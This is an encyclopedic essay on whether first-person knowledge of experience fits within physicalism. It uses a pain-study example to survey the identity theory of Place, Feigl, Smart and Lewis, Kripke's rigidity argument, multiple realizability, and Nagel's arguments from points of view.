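# Whether first-person and third-person knowledge can coexist within physicalism

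## The question, and what physicalism does and does not say

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, including people and their minds. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it allows for what a person knows about her own experience by having it. Suppose Ana, a volunteer in a pain study, lies in a brain scanner with a hot metal plate against her forearm, and it hurts. In the next room, Ben, a neuroscientist, watches her brain activity on a screen.

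Ana knows that she is in pain, and she knows what the pain is like. She cannot see the screen, and she may never have heard of a neuron. She has first-person knowledge, which a subject has about its own states or situation by being in them, and typically expresses with "I", "this" or "what it is like". Ben has third-person knowledge, which anyone can get by observation, instruments or books, without being the thing in question. He knows which parts of Ana's brain are active and how strongly. From this, and from what she tells him over the intercom, he also knows that she is in pain. The question is whether he and Ana know the same fact.

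One natural answer is that Ana and Ben know the same thing, since there is one event and they found out about it by different routes, much as one person feels the rain while another reads the gauge. Another is that they do not, because Ana knows something no screen could show. A philosopher who says that Ana has something Ben lacks may be making any of three claims, and physicalists can accept some of them much more easily than others.

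### Three claims about Ana

The mildest claim is that there is first-person knowledge. It concerns how Ana knows her state, which is by being in it, whereas Ben knows it by measuring it. It doesn't imply anything about whether the state is physical or whether Ben could come to know everything she knows. A physicalist can easily accept it, since a brain may well register its own states by a route that no other brain shares.

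Suppose Ben was born unable to feel pain. He has read everything written on the subject, but there still seems to be something about Ana's state that he has not fully grasped, namely that it feels like *this*. If so, there are epistemically subjective facts, which obtain for everyone but which only someone who has had the relevant experience can fully know. Ana's pain feels the way it does whether Ana or Ben is thinking about it. Ben can't fully know how it feels because he has never felt pain, whereas Cleo, who once burned her own arm in the same way, can know this without being Ana.

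Believing in epistemically subjective facts goes well beyond the claim about knowledge, because being in a state does not always teach a person anything. In *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, Howell (2009) gives the example of a salt pill: someone who has read what the pill does to the blood may learn nothing more by swallowing one. Anyone who believes in epistemically subjective facts must hold that pain differs from the pill in this respect. The difficulty also arises outside physics. Crane, in *Subjective knowledge*, contrasts such facts with "book-learning" facts and points out that a complete dualist psychology, describing an immaterial mind, would not convey what an experience is like any better than neuroscience does.

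Cleo knows what Ana's pain is like and that Ana is the one who has it, but Cleo is not in pain. When Ana thinks "I am in pain", her thought is true from her standpoint but not from Cleo's or Ben's. A first-personal fact would be a fact that holds from one subject's standpoint but not from another's. First-person realists believe that reality includes such facts, and that they are not just third-personal facts reworded. In *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, Builes describes the view as the thesis that one's own perspective on the world is metaphysically privileged in some way.

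*The first-personal argument against physicalism* (List 2023) sets out an obvious reply before rejecting it. According to this reply, when Ana says "I am in pain", she states the fact that Ana is in pain at that time, which Ben can state too. The word "I" is part of how she represents the fact, not part of the fact itself. A physicalist who takes this line can agree that Ana has first-person knowledge, and even that Ben will never fully know how her pain feels, while still denying that there are first-personal facts. Howell and Crane both hold that physicalists should accept facts that only experience or a certain position can fully reveal. Other physicalists concede less and say that Ben lacks an ability or a concept, rather than knowledge of a fact.

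Each step therefore adds to what the world is taken to contain, although the steps do not strictly entail one another. A philosopher could believe that "I am Ana" states a first-personal fact and also think that a good enough book would teach Ben what pain is like. The vocabulary is also not fully settled. Crane's "subjective facts" include facts that a person can learn only from a certain position, such as what a man lost in a forest learns when he finds his place on the map and says "I am here!". Crane does not conclude that the forest contains anything non-physical.

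Part of the disagreement over whether Ana and Ben know the same fact is about how to count facts. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for the planet Venus. An astronomer who knew that Hesperus shines in the evening, and later discovered that Phosphorus does, learned something. He learned a second fact if facts are what people learn, but there was only ever one fact if facts are whatever in the world makes beliefs true. Crane thinks that both ways of counting are legitimate, and that the first, which is finer, is hard to avoid when the subject is knowledge. On the finer count, Ana may well know a fact that Ben does not. That alone is compatible with physicalism, so long as a single physical state of Ana's makes both of their beliefs true.

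### Identity, supervenience and grounding

Ana jerks her arm away because it hurts, and this gives us a reason to think her pain is physical. Physiologists can trace the movement back through muscle and nerve, and nobody expects them to find a non-physical cause on the way. If the pain were non-physical, either it would do nothing or the movement would have two independent causes, each sufficient by itself. Crane (2025), in *The Mind-Body Problem*, calls this the main philosophical argument for physicalism.

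Physicalists draw different conclusions from it because "everything is physical" can mean several things. The most demanding reading is a claim about identity. According to the type identity theory, each kind of experience is identical to a kind of brain state or process, just as the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Extended to everything, this becomes type physicalism, the view that every property that anything actually has is identical to a physical property. Identifying experiences with brain processes does not deny that experiences exist. Chemists who identified water with H2O did not deny that water exists, and an identity theorist who says that Ana's pain is a brain process still holds that she is in pain.

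Many philosophers think identity is too strong a requirement. Creatures with very different bodies may share the same kind of experience, such as pain, a possibility known as multiple realizability. If they do, pain cannot be identical to any single kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) adds a non-mental example, the legal power that the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit has over lower courts. That power is hardly identical to any physical property, yet the existence of appeal courts does not refute physicalism.

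Supervenience is a weaker relation. A-facts supervene on B-facts if the A-facts could not differ without some difference in the B-facts. David Lewis illustrated the idea in 1986 with a picture printed by a dot-matrix printer. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, and yet "all there is to the picture is dots and non-dots". Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless one has a dot somewhere that the other does not. On the supervenience version of physicalism, every fact depends on the physical facts the way the picture's symmetry depends on its dots. On this view, if you reproduced Ana and her surroundings down to the last particle, you would also reproduce her pain.

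Applied to whole worlds, the thesis is that physicalism is true of our world if and only if every possible world that is a physical duplicate of ours is a duplicate in all respects. Howell amends this because a possible world physically just like ours but with an added ghost would make physicalism false of our world, and a ghost in another possible world should not count against physicalism here. He requires only that each physical duplicate of our world either be a complete duplicate or contain one as a proper part. He does not simply exclude worlds with ghosts, because physicalism ought to be false if brain states guaranteed beliefs only where there were no ghosts to interfere.

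The "could not" in these definitions is strict. A dualist may agree that, given the actual laws of nature, a brain in the state Ben records always comes with pain. The supervenience physicalist claims that no possible world could be a complete physical duplicate of ours and contain a counterpart of Ana who feels nothing. Philosophers call such a counterpart, physically the same as a person but without experience, a zombie. The dualist and the physicalist expect the same results from Ben's scans, so the scans cannot decide between them.

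Supervenience may also be too weak to capture what physicalists mean. Kit Fine's example is the set whose only member is Socrates. It exists in every world where Socrates exists, but a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. Someone could similarly hold that pain is wholly non-physical but that brains necessitate it. The Stanford entry calls this position necessitation dualism and treats it as a reason to look for a stronger definition. Crane, in his 2025 article, disagrees because dualism requires the mental to be independent of the physical, which supervenience excludes. Some of that disagreement is about who counts as a dualist, but some of it is substantive, because a claim that two things must occur together does not explain why they must.

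Grounding is meant to supply the explanation. Physical properties ground the others if things have those others in virtue of having the physical ones. Stoljar (2025), in *Physicalism*, his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares this to an apple being red in virtue of being a specific shade of red. On the grounding version of physicalism, Ana is in pain in virtue of what is going on in her nervous system. Grounding runs one way, whereas any set of facts trivially supervenes on itself. Jessica Wilson has objected that grounding is so general that it leaves open most of what philosophers of mind want to know, including whether mental states have any effects.

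For the question about Ana and Ben, the most useful definition of physicalism is a weak one, on which every fact is either physical or necessitated by the physical facts. List chooses this definition, known as supervenience, because practically every physicalist accepts it. An argument that defeats it therefore defeats the stronger versions too.

Philosophers differ on which facts count as physical. The usual candidates are the properties that physical theory describes, or those that ordinary physical objects such as rocks and planets have. Howell instead requires that the basic physical features be neither experiential nor representational, so anything that has experiences has them because of features that are not themselves experiences. None of these proposals settles the dispute in advance by defining "physical" as "fully knowable from outside".

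### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in the world

Physicalism is a thesis about what exists. Stoljar stresses that it is not a thesis about how to study people, and that it does not entail that neuroscience should absorb psychology. Present-day physicalists also don't hold that "Ana is in pain" means the same as some sentence about neurons, a view that readers often attribute to Otto Neurath's work from the 1930s. Because physicalism concerns what exists, Ben's inability to know or deduce something does not by itself refute it.

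Opponents of physicalism need to get from a claim about what we can know to a claim about what the physical facts necessitate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes how several well-known arguments do this. They start from an epistemic gap, such as the claim that nobody could deduce what pain is like from the complete physical truth. They then infer a metaphysical gap, that the physical facts do not necessitate what pain is like, and conclude that physicalism is false. Some physicalists deny the epistemic gap, while others accept it but reject the inference.

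Lewis's dots show one way the inference can fail. A list of coordinates for a million dots settles whether the picture shows a face, but someone reading the list may have no idea whether it does. That reader could find out, though, by plotting the dots. Water illustrates a deeper gap. Saul Kripke argued that water could not have been anything other than H2O, but that nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. A posteriori physicalists think the brain and experience are related in the same way. On their view, the physical facts necessitate Ana's pain, but no amount of reasoning from those facts would reveal that they do. A priori physicalists hold that an ideal reasoner with all the physical facts could work it out.

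The comparison with water raises a problem for a posteriori physicalists. Frank Jackson, who invented the story of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour, pressed this point in 1995. We cannot deduce that water covers most of the planet from the premise that H2O does. We can if we add that H2O is the clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and oceans. The first deduction failed only because the physical account was incomplete. If pain were like water, a full enough physical account should tell Ben what pain is like. A posteriori physicalists therefore need to explain why more physical detail would not help him, without saying that the account leaves out something non-physical.

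This line of defence does not address the argument from first-personal facts. List argues that all the third-personal facts together leave open which of the people in the world is *me*. That would be a gap in the world itself, not one inferred from what Ben cannot know.

### The main answers, and who holds them

Some philosophers deny that anything real corresponds to what Ana takes herself to know about how her pain feels. Identity theorists reply that something does, and that it is the brain process Ben is studying. Perspectival physicalists hold that Ana's account and Ben's are two physically embodied perspectives on the same event, which she undergoes and he observes. The remaining answer is to give up physicalism, though not necessarily for dualism. List thinks first-personal facts would be just as hard to fit into standard dualism, because it also describes minds from outside.

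The 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives a rough idea of how common these views are among philosophers. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it, so the results may partly reflect who chose to reply. On the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1% non-physicalism. On zombies, 36.5% said they were conceivable but not possible, which amounts to accepting a gap between the physical and the conscious in what people can conceive, but not in what exists. Another 24.4% thought zombies were metaphysically possible, and 16.4% thought they were inconceivable.

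About a thousand respondents answered a more specific question about theories of consciousness, and they could endorse more than one. Of these, 33.0% endorsed functionalism, the view that a state counts as pain because of its causal role. Dualism received 22.0%, panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout the physical world) 7.5%, and eliminativism 4.5%, while 22.7% gave some other answer. The identity theory, which set the terms of the modern debate in the 1950s, received 13.3%.

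## The type identity theory and its account of first-person reports, 1956 to 1980

Many physicalists of the early 1950s were behaviourists, who held that to have an itch is to have a tendency to scratch. On that view, Ana's pain consists in what she does or would do, which Ben can study as well as she can, so she has very little to know about from the inside. U. T. Place, a British philosopher and psychologist, accepted this kind of account for believing, wanting and intending, but not for pains, mental images or the way things look, which he took to be real processes inside the person. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), he argued that one can accept such inner processes without being a dualist, because they might be processes in the brain.

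### Clouds, lightning and the inner screen

Place conceded that "Ana is in pain" does not mean the same as any sentence about neurons. Ana can describe her pain without knowing that she has a brain, she and Ben check their statements in entirely different ways, and one can say without contradiction that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. But Place denied that this makes the pain and the neural process two things. The word "is" gives a definition in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", but in "his table is an old packing case" it introduces what the table consists of. Nobody could learn that from the meaning of "table", yet the table and the packing case are the same object.

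People can miss an identity of this kind, as they might with a cloud. It looks like a white mass from a distance and a fog of droplets from inside. Nobody can make both observations at once, so the two descriptions stay unconnected in our language. But an observer can move from one view to the other, whereas Ana will never find a nerve impulse by attending more closely to her arm. Place thought lightning was a better comparison, because looking closely at a flash doesn't reveal the electric charges either.

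According to Place, we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account directly explains what the ordinary observer reports. Physicists identify lightning with moving charges because charges moving through the air produce the light that makes people say they saw a flash. It isn't enough that two things always occur together. The tides keep step with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks that a tide table is a record of the moon. By this test, Ben would show that Ana's pain is a brain process by showing how that process leads her to say what she says about it.

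Charles Sherrington, a physiologist, had thought it hopeless to explain experience by brain processes, since nothing in the brain resembles the bright disc that a person sees when she looks at the sun. Place replied that Sherrington had committed the "phenomenological fallacy", Place's name for the mistake of supposing that people who describe their experience are describing objects on an internal cinema screen. When someone reports a green after-image, nothing in front of her or in her brain is green, so if she is describing a green object, it must be a non-physical one. Place thought she was not describing a green object. She learned the word "green" from leaves and lamps, and she now means that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light. A physiologist then has to find a brain process of the sort that green light normally causes, and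 to explain how people learn to say "it looks green" when they doubt that anything is green.

This is a good answer to Sherrington, because it removes the green object that physics had no room for. But explaining Ana's words may not be enough to explain her pain. A dualist could agree that her brain accounts for everything she says over the intercom and still think that the pain is something other than brain activity.

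### One event known in two ways

Herbert Feigl, an Austrian philosopher working in Minnesota, came closer than Place to stating the question about Ana and Ben. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued 1967), he defended "twofold access or double knowledge". Ana knows her pain by acquaintance, meaning that she has it. Ben knows it by description, as whatever produces a certain pattern on his instruments. Feigl argued that knowing a thing by description does not settle what it is like for someone acquainted with it. Ben knows from his theory where Ana's brain process is, what it causes and how it is organised, while Ana is acquainted with that same process.

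Feigl compared the two of them to a man lost in a jungle and a cartographer in an aeroplane above him. The man sees the trees around him and the cartographer can fix the man's position far more accurately, but both are looking at the same patch of jungle. Feigl warned that the comparison was misleading if taken literally. The man and the cartographer both get evidence about the jungle by looking at it, but Ana has her pain without having evidence of it in that sense.

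He also answered people who think it obvious that a feeling cannot be a lump of grey tissue. He argued that greyness is how a brain looks to someone who sees it through an open skull. It is part of the surgeon's evidence about the brain, and someone who takes it for the nature of the brain process has confused the evidence with the process itself.

Feigl admitted that no conceivable observation could decide between the identity theory and parallelism, the view that mental and physical events are two separate series that always correspond. He imagined an "autocerebroscope", a device that would let Ana watch her own brain activity on a screen while she attended to her pain. If the pain grew, she might see the activity grow with it, but a parallelist would predict the same thing. Feigl preferred identity because it was simpler and because he saw no good reason to believe in a second series of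 events.

J. J. C. Smart, then teaching in Adelaide, agreed. He compared dualists to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God had created the earth about 4000 B.C. with the fossils already in the rocks. Nothing could refute Gosse, but he had to accept millions of facts without any explanation. Smart thought that dualists similarly had to accept a large number of basic laws, unlike any others in nature, linking particular arrangements of billions of neurons to particular sensations.

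### Smart's orange after-image

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) asks what he is reporting when he says that he has a yellowish-orange after-image. On one reading of Wittgenstein, he is not reporting anything, and "I am in pain" is a sophisticated sort of wince. Smart was attracted to this view because it leaves no sensations for the physicalist to explain, but he could not quite believe it, since people who say these things seem to be making genuine reports. He concluded that they are reporting brain processes, although they do not describe them as such.

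To explain how people can report brain processes without knowing that they are brain processes, Smart offered a rough paraphrase. A person who reports an orange after-image is saying that something is going on in him which is like what goes on when he is awake, has his eyes open and is looking at an orange in good light. Smart called the words "something is going on which is like" topic-neutral because they do not specify whether what is going on is in the brain or in an immaterial soul. A peasant in ancient Greece who believed, as Aristotle did, that the brain is an organ for cooling the body could still have made the report truthfully. In the same way, a person who has never heard of doctors can truthfully report that someone is in the room when the doctor is there.

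The paraphrase also attributes the colour to the orange rather than to the experience of seeing it, so it doesn't matter that a surgeon would find nothing orange in Smart's head. To avoid reintroducing colour as a special inner quality, Smart defined colours by the discriminations people make. Roughly, a thing is red if a normal observer would have trouble picking it out of a heap of geranium petals but not out of a heap of lettuce leaves.

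Smart thought the hardest objection was one he credited to the philosopher Max Black. Astronomers could discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star because people had picked out one planet by two different properties, where it appears before sunrise and where it appears after sunset. Suppose that Ana's pain is a brain process. She picks it out by how it feels, and Ben picks it out by its pattern of neural activity. Since neither can deduce the other's description from their own, they seem to be relying on two different properties. Ben's is physical, but Ana's seems not to be. A philosopher could therefore accept that the pain is the brain process and still be a property dualist, who believes that this one process has both physical and non-physical properties.

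Smart replied that Ana reports her pain as being like what happens when something burns her. She does not use a special property to pick out the pain, and she can report the likeness without knowing in what respect the two are alike, though that respect may well be neural. He was not certain that people can report a likeness without being able to say what it consists in, and he said this was the objection he was least confident of having met. In *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson*, Smart (2006) still called the topic-neutral idea "absolutely vital" to the identity theory, since without it "we would be landed with property dualism".

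The reply succeeds as an account of reports. People often see that two sisters look alike without being able to say how, and a brain could surely compare its own states without describing them. The reply does less well as an account of what Ana knows. Ben, who has never felt pain, can truly say that something is going on in Ana like what goes on in her when a hot plate touches her skin, and he can know this as well as she does. If he is still missing something, the topic-neutral sentence leaves it out. Maxwell (1968), in *Understanding Sensations*, drew roughly this conclusion. He held that sensations are brain processes, but that there are facts about them that no physical theory can describe. Many later physicalists have answered Black by appealing to phenomenal concepts, which people normally acquire by having the relevant experience.

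### Lewis's argument from causal roles

Place, Feigl and Smart argued that a physicalist can identify experiences with brain processes, and that it is simpler to do so. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) wanted to show that a physicalist must do so. He used the example of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. To be unlocked is to be in the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls. Suppose we take the lock apart and find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, and the lock opens when they are in line. Then, for locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots in line. This follows from what we meant by "unlocked" and what we found inside, so we don't also need to argue that the identification is simpler than its rivals.

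The argument about experience runs in the same way:

1. What makes a state an experience of a certain kind is its causal role, that is, its typical causes and effects. Tissue damage typically causes pain, and pain typically causes wincing, withdrawal and complaint.
2. Physical events have only physical explanations, so far as they have explanations at all.
3. Wincing and withdrawal are physical events, so a non-physical state could not be what causes them, and could not fill the role of pain.
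4. The only physical states that could plausibly fill the role are states of the nervous system.
5. Pain is therefore a state of the nervous system.

Lewis presented the first premise as a generalisation of Smart's paraphrase. He required the paraphrase to mention causes and effects, not mere accompaniments, and allowed it to mention other experiences. He could therefore say of introspection, as Smart had not, that part of the role of pain is to reliably cause further experiences in which the person is aware of it. Ana's knowledge that she is in pain is then an effect of the pain, much as the jerk of her arm is.

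An epiphenomenalist, who believes that experiences are non-physical by-products of the brain, might object that experiences accompany their neural causes so exactly that they should count equally as causes of the behaviour. Lewis answered that a machine's "power on" light may be on exactly when the current is flowing, but it doesn't make the motor turn. Ana's brain might produce such non-physical by-products, but they would not be her pain, because they would do none of the things that pain does.

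Both premises are open to question. Lewis said that he did not offer to prove the first, and many people reject it because they think pain is defined by how it feels, not by what it does. They have no reason to accept a conclusion that depends on it. According to *Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012), Lewis argues for a weak version of the second premise and then uses a stronger one. The weak version is that we never need to go outside physics to explain a physical event. The argument needs the stronger claim that nothing outside physics ever helps to cause one. A dualist could therefore avoid the conclusion by holding that the movement of Ana's arm has two sufficient causes, one physical and one not. Few philosophers find that attractive, but the weak version does not rule it out.

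### Kripke on pain and heat

Place, Feigl, Smart and Lewis all said that experiences are brain states as a matter of fact, not necessity. They thought the same was true of the identity between lightning and electricity. Scott Soames, in *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), explains that Kripke thought they were wrong about both.

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, starts from the idea of a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them. It is therefore contingent that Franklin was the inventor of bifocals. If two rigid terms refer to the same thing, however, they both refer to it in every world where it exists, so the identity is necessary. Kripke held that "heat" and "molecular motion" are both rigid, so heat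 could not have been anything else, even though it took experiments to find out what it was. Such a truth is an a posteriori necessity, like the identity of water with H2O.

Kripke took "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" to be rigid too. (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use "C-fibre stimulation" as a stand-in for whatever the right brain state turns out to be.) If pain is C-fibre stimulation, it is necessarily so, and neither could exist without the other. Yet it certainly seems that one could exist without the other. A physicalist who keeps the identity has to show that this appearance is an illusion.

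Kripke had already explained how such illusions arise in other cases. It may seem that a certain wooden table could have turned out to be made of ice. Kripke held that this table could not have been, but that a different table, made of ice, could have stood in the same spot and looked and felt exactly like it. Similarly, we identify heat by the sensation it gives us, but it could have failed to give us that sensation. There might have been creatures who felt nothing from molecular motion, or who had the sensation of heat from some other cause. People who imagine heat without molecular motion are really imagining the sensation of heat without molecular motion, which is possible.

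This kind of explanation doesn't work for pain. A situation in which nobody feels pain is one in which there is no pain, so we can't explain away the thought of C-fibre stimulation without pain by saying that we are really imagining C-fibre stimulation that nobody *feels* as pain. We feel heat through a sensation that is distinct from the heat, but pain is itself a sensation. Kripke illustrated the difference by imagining God creating the world. Once God has made the molecules move fast enough, he has made heat, and he only has to create beings who feel it. But after he has made C-fibres and stimulated them, he still seems to have to decide whether the creature will feel pain, a tickle or nothing.

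Feigl came close to the same point when he admitted that Ana has no evidence for her pain, only the pain itself. This was a minor qualification to his jungle comparison, but for Kripke it was the reason no comparison of that sort would work.

Lewis could reject the argument at the start because he denied that "pain" is rigid. He held that it refers to whatever state fills a certain causal role, and a different state might have filled it. The identity of pain with a particular brain state is then contingent, so there is no illusion of contingency to explain. Kripke found it absurd that, on this view, the very pain Ana now has could have existed without being a pain, or a mental state of any kind. Lewis could soften this by distinguishing the brain state from the attribute of being in pain, which is the attribute of being in *some* state that fills the role. Nobody could have that attribute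 without being in pain. Pelman, in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, agrees that the dispute depends on whether the word is rigid. He proposes to settle it by asking which view better respects the intuition that a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain. Lewis can respect this intuition only if a state fills the role whenever it feels like pain, and vice versa, but his opponents think a state could do one without the other.

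Another response is to accept Kripke's claim that the identity is necessary but explain the illusion differently. Perhaps we can imagine pain without C-fibres because we have two concepts of one state and no reasoning connects them, not because we are imagining something that resembles pain. Kripke left room for this, writing that the failure of the usual moves was "no proof that no moves are available", though he thought it counted heavily against materialism. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, kept Kripke's intuition but treated it as a point about knowledge. Being able to conceive of C-fibre stimulation without pain shows that we don't understand why the one should be the other, but it doesn't show that they are distinct.

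If "pain" is a rigid designator, Kripke's argument rules out the founders' version of the theory, which held that the identity between pain and a brain state is contingent. A necessary identity may still be true, but anyone who defends it has to explain why it seems contingent. The explanation Kripke gives for the identity of heat with molecular motion does not work for pain.

### Octopuses, corkscrews and birds

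Kripke's argument would apply even if only humans felt pain, whereas the objection from multiple realizability depends on other creatures feeling it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in the 1960s, observing that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and even octopuses seem able to feel pain. He thought they were more likely to share a state that has the same function but different physical forms than to share a single kind of brain state.

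Feigl had already raised a similar worry. Physicists identify temperature with mean molecular energy, even though countless arrangements of molecules correspond to any given temperature. But if many different brain states accompanied a single felt pain, he thought it would be implausible to identify the pain with the whole collection.

Lewis had an easier answer, since he had identified being unlocked with a line of slots only *for these locks*. According to his abstract of a 1969 review, printed in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, he suggested that a mental term may denote different brain states in different species, or even in different individuals. Pain would be one state in humans and another in octopuses, just as the winning number differs from one lottery to the next. Humans and octopuses in pain share the attribute of being in some state that fills the role of pain.

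This requires saying which group a creature belongs to, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets out Lewis's later answer in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). A creature is in pain if it is in the state that fills the role of pain in the appropriate population. Four things help make a population appropriate: it is ours, the creature belongs to it, the creature is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind such as a species. A Martian whose pain has a different physical basis counts as being in pain because he is in the state that fills the role in Martians. A madman whose pain has odd causes and effects counts because he is in the state that fills the role in other people. What makes the madman's state pain therefore depends partly on other people, which is strange because he is supposed to know the state simply by being in it.

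In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question whether the problem arises as often as philosophers assume. They point out that physical variety is not enough for multiple realisation. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours are not two ways of being a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A slight difference in handle length does affect how a corkscrew works, but it is ordinary variation within a kind. For genuine multiple realisation, one science must put two things in the same kind and another must put them in different kinds. The differences must also affect how each does its job, and must go beyond normal variation among individuals.

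Many of the standard examples fail this test. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, report that on closer inspection the two systems often differ psychologically as well, or differ physically only in minor ways. They were not persuaded by the much-discussed case of ferrets whose visual signals were rerouted to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that they had chosen an unpromising example. He suggested the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads, which continues to work as the head grows from infancy to adulthood. Polger and Shapiro answered that nobody had ever thought that kind of variation was an obstacle to identifying psychological states with physical ones.

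Some philosophers think such evidence is irrelevant because we can imagine aliens or androids in pain, and the mere possibility is enough to refute the identity. Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, respond that a lack of good actual cases should make it harder, not easier, to show that there could be some. Janet Levin, in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes their remark about the *Star Trek* android that "stories about Commander Data are not data". She also notes that they don't address the purely conceptual arguments against type identity, so their book offers no help against Kripke.

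Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realisation sometimes happens, as with the compound eyes of insects and the camera eyes of mammals. In *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017), they defend only "a limited sort of identity theory", on which some psychological capacities are identical to neural processes and others may not be. A reviewer for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, in *Thomas W. Polger and Lawrence A. Shapiro, The Multiple Realization Book*, wondered whether a test that yields so few natural examples might be testing for the wrong thing.

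Later work has both supported and challenged the identity theory. Maimon and Hemmo examined several cases of brain reorganisation and concluded that it comes from mechanisms that were already there, which they think strengthens the theory. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, argued against Polger and Shapiro that animals do realise consciousness in more than one way, though only within constraints. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies published in *Science* in February 2025, which found that birds and mammals separately evolved surprisingly similar circuits for intelligence. An identity theorist might welcome the similarity, but the studies were about intelligence rather than pain, and circuits can be similar without being of the same kind.

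How similar two brains must be to share a state depends on how detailed the description of that state is. With enough detail, no two human brains are ever in the same state, and Ana and Cleo have never had the same kind of pain. A bird and a human may well share a state if the description is broad enough. On present evidence, it is still reasonable to hypothesize that human pain is identical to a kind of human brain state, but few people now expect a single neural kind to cover pain in octopuses as well.

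### One fact, two routes

If the identity theory is right, Ana and Ben know about the same thing, because Ana's pain is a state of her nervous system. That state makes her aware of it through connections inside her own head, and makes Ben aware of it through a scanner and a screen. If we count facts by what makes beliefs true, they know one fact in two ways. The theory does not require Ana to give up her belief that she is in pain, or to translate it into Ben's terms before it can be true.

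It does change the standing of her report. Smart considered the objection that a person who sincerely reports an after-image cannot be wrong, whereas anyone can be wrong about a brain process. He replied that we have adopted a rule of language by which we normally accept what the person says, because there is as yet no other test for what someone is experiencing. A much better theory of the brain might provide one, and Ben's instruments could then in principle count as evidence against Ana's report. Lewis's account supports the same conclusion. If her awareness of the pain is an effect of the pain, it is at least conceivable that the pain could occur without the awareness.

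Feigl thought that talk of feelings and talk of brain states might eventually merge. He imagined teaching a child to use codes for brain states in place of ordinary words for feelings, so that she would say "17-9-6-53-12" where we would say that we were tense and impatient but hopeful. She would use the codes naturally, from introspection, without knowing that they had anything to do with brains. If she later became a neuroscientist, she would find that she had been speaking a crude and sketchy form of the language of neuroscience.

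Ben could learn these codes too, and could apply the one for pain to Ana more accurately than she could herself, but he could not learn it as the child did, by being in the state while somebody taught him the word. Feigl described a case much like Ben's. Feigl could hear entire passages from symphonies in his head, and a psychologist who lacked this ability could still study it. Feigl thought it would be extravagant to suppose that the two of them were talking about different processes. He seems right that the process is the same, but that does not settle whether the psychologist, who has never heard music in that way, could learn everything there is to know about it.

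## Thomas Nagel's argument from points of view, 1965 to 1986

Suppose someone writes a complete scientific account of everyone in the building on the day of Ana's scan. Ben could read all of it without learning what pain is like. If Ana had lost her memory, she could read it without learning which person in it was her. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel based an argument on each omission. He published the argument about who one is in 1965 and the one about what experience is like in 1974. Later authors usually develop only one, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

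### "I am Thomas Nagel"

In his 1965 paper "Physicalism", Nagel imagines describing the whole world without indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Smythe and Evans (2016) quote the passage at length in *Nagel's Criticism Of Physicalism*. The description covers every physical object and every person's memories, thoughts and sensations, so it includes Thomas Nagel and his thoughts and feelings. Yet it seems to omit one fact, which he would express by saying "I am Thomas Nagel".

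This argument would hold even if experience were easy to describe. If Ben could learn from a book what pain is like, Ana still could not learn from it which person she was. Adding a soul to the description would not help, because even a full account of the soul would leave open whether it was mine. Nagel concluded that the self is not a substance, because any substance could be described along with everything else in the world without settling whether it was me.

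Smythe and Evans reply that this conclusion does not follow. Without indexicals I can't say which person I am or which chair is *this* one, yet nobody infers that the chair is not physical. If two people in a room each write a complete description of it, their descriptions will match only if both leave out who is writing. We can't infer anything from that omission about what sort of thing a writer is.

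That is a good reply to the claim that I cannot be a body, but a defender of Nagel can give up that claim and keep the premise. If "I am Thomas Nagel" states a fact, and the complete description leaves it open, then the description does not settle every fact, whatever I am made of. List later used this version of the argument against physicalism.

Nagel did not regard the argument as a refutation of physicalism. In the same paper, he wrote that physicalism "repels me although I am persuaded of its truth" (quoted in Tümkaya, 2021, *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*). He was troubled by the thought that he could not be a mere physical object, or even "anything in the world at all", a worry that applied as much to souls as to bodies.

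### Bats and Martians

Nagel's best-known paper, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), starts by defining an organism as having conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats navigate by echolocation, making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Scientists can discover how a bat's brain does this and which shapes and distances the bat can tell apart. But none of our senses works this way, so we have no basis for imagining the bat's experience. A woman who pictures herself hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth learns, at most, what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat.

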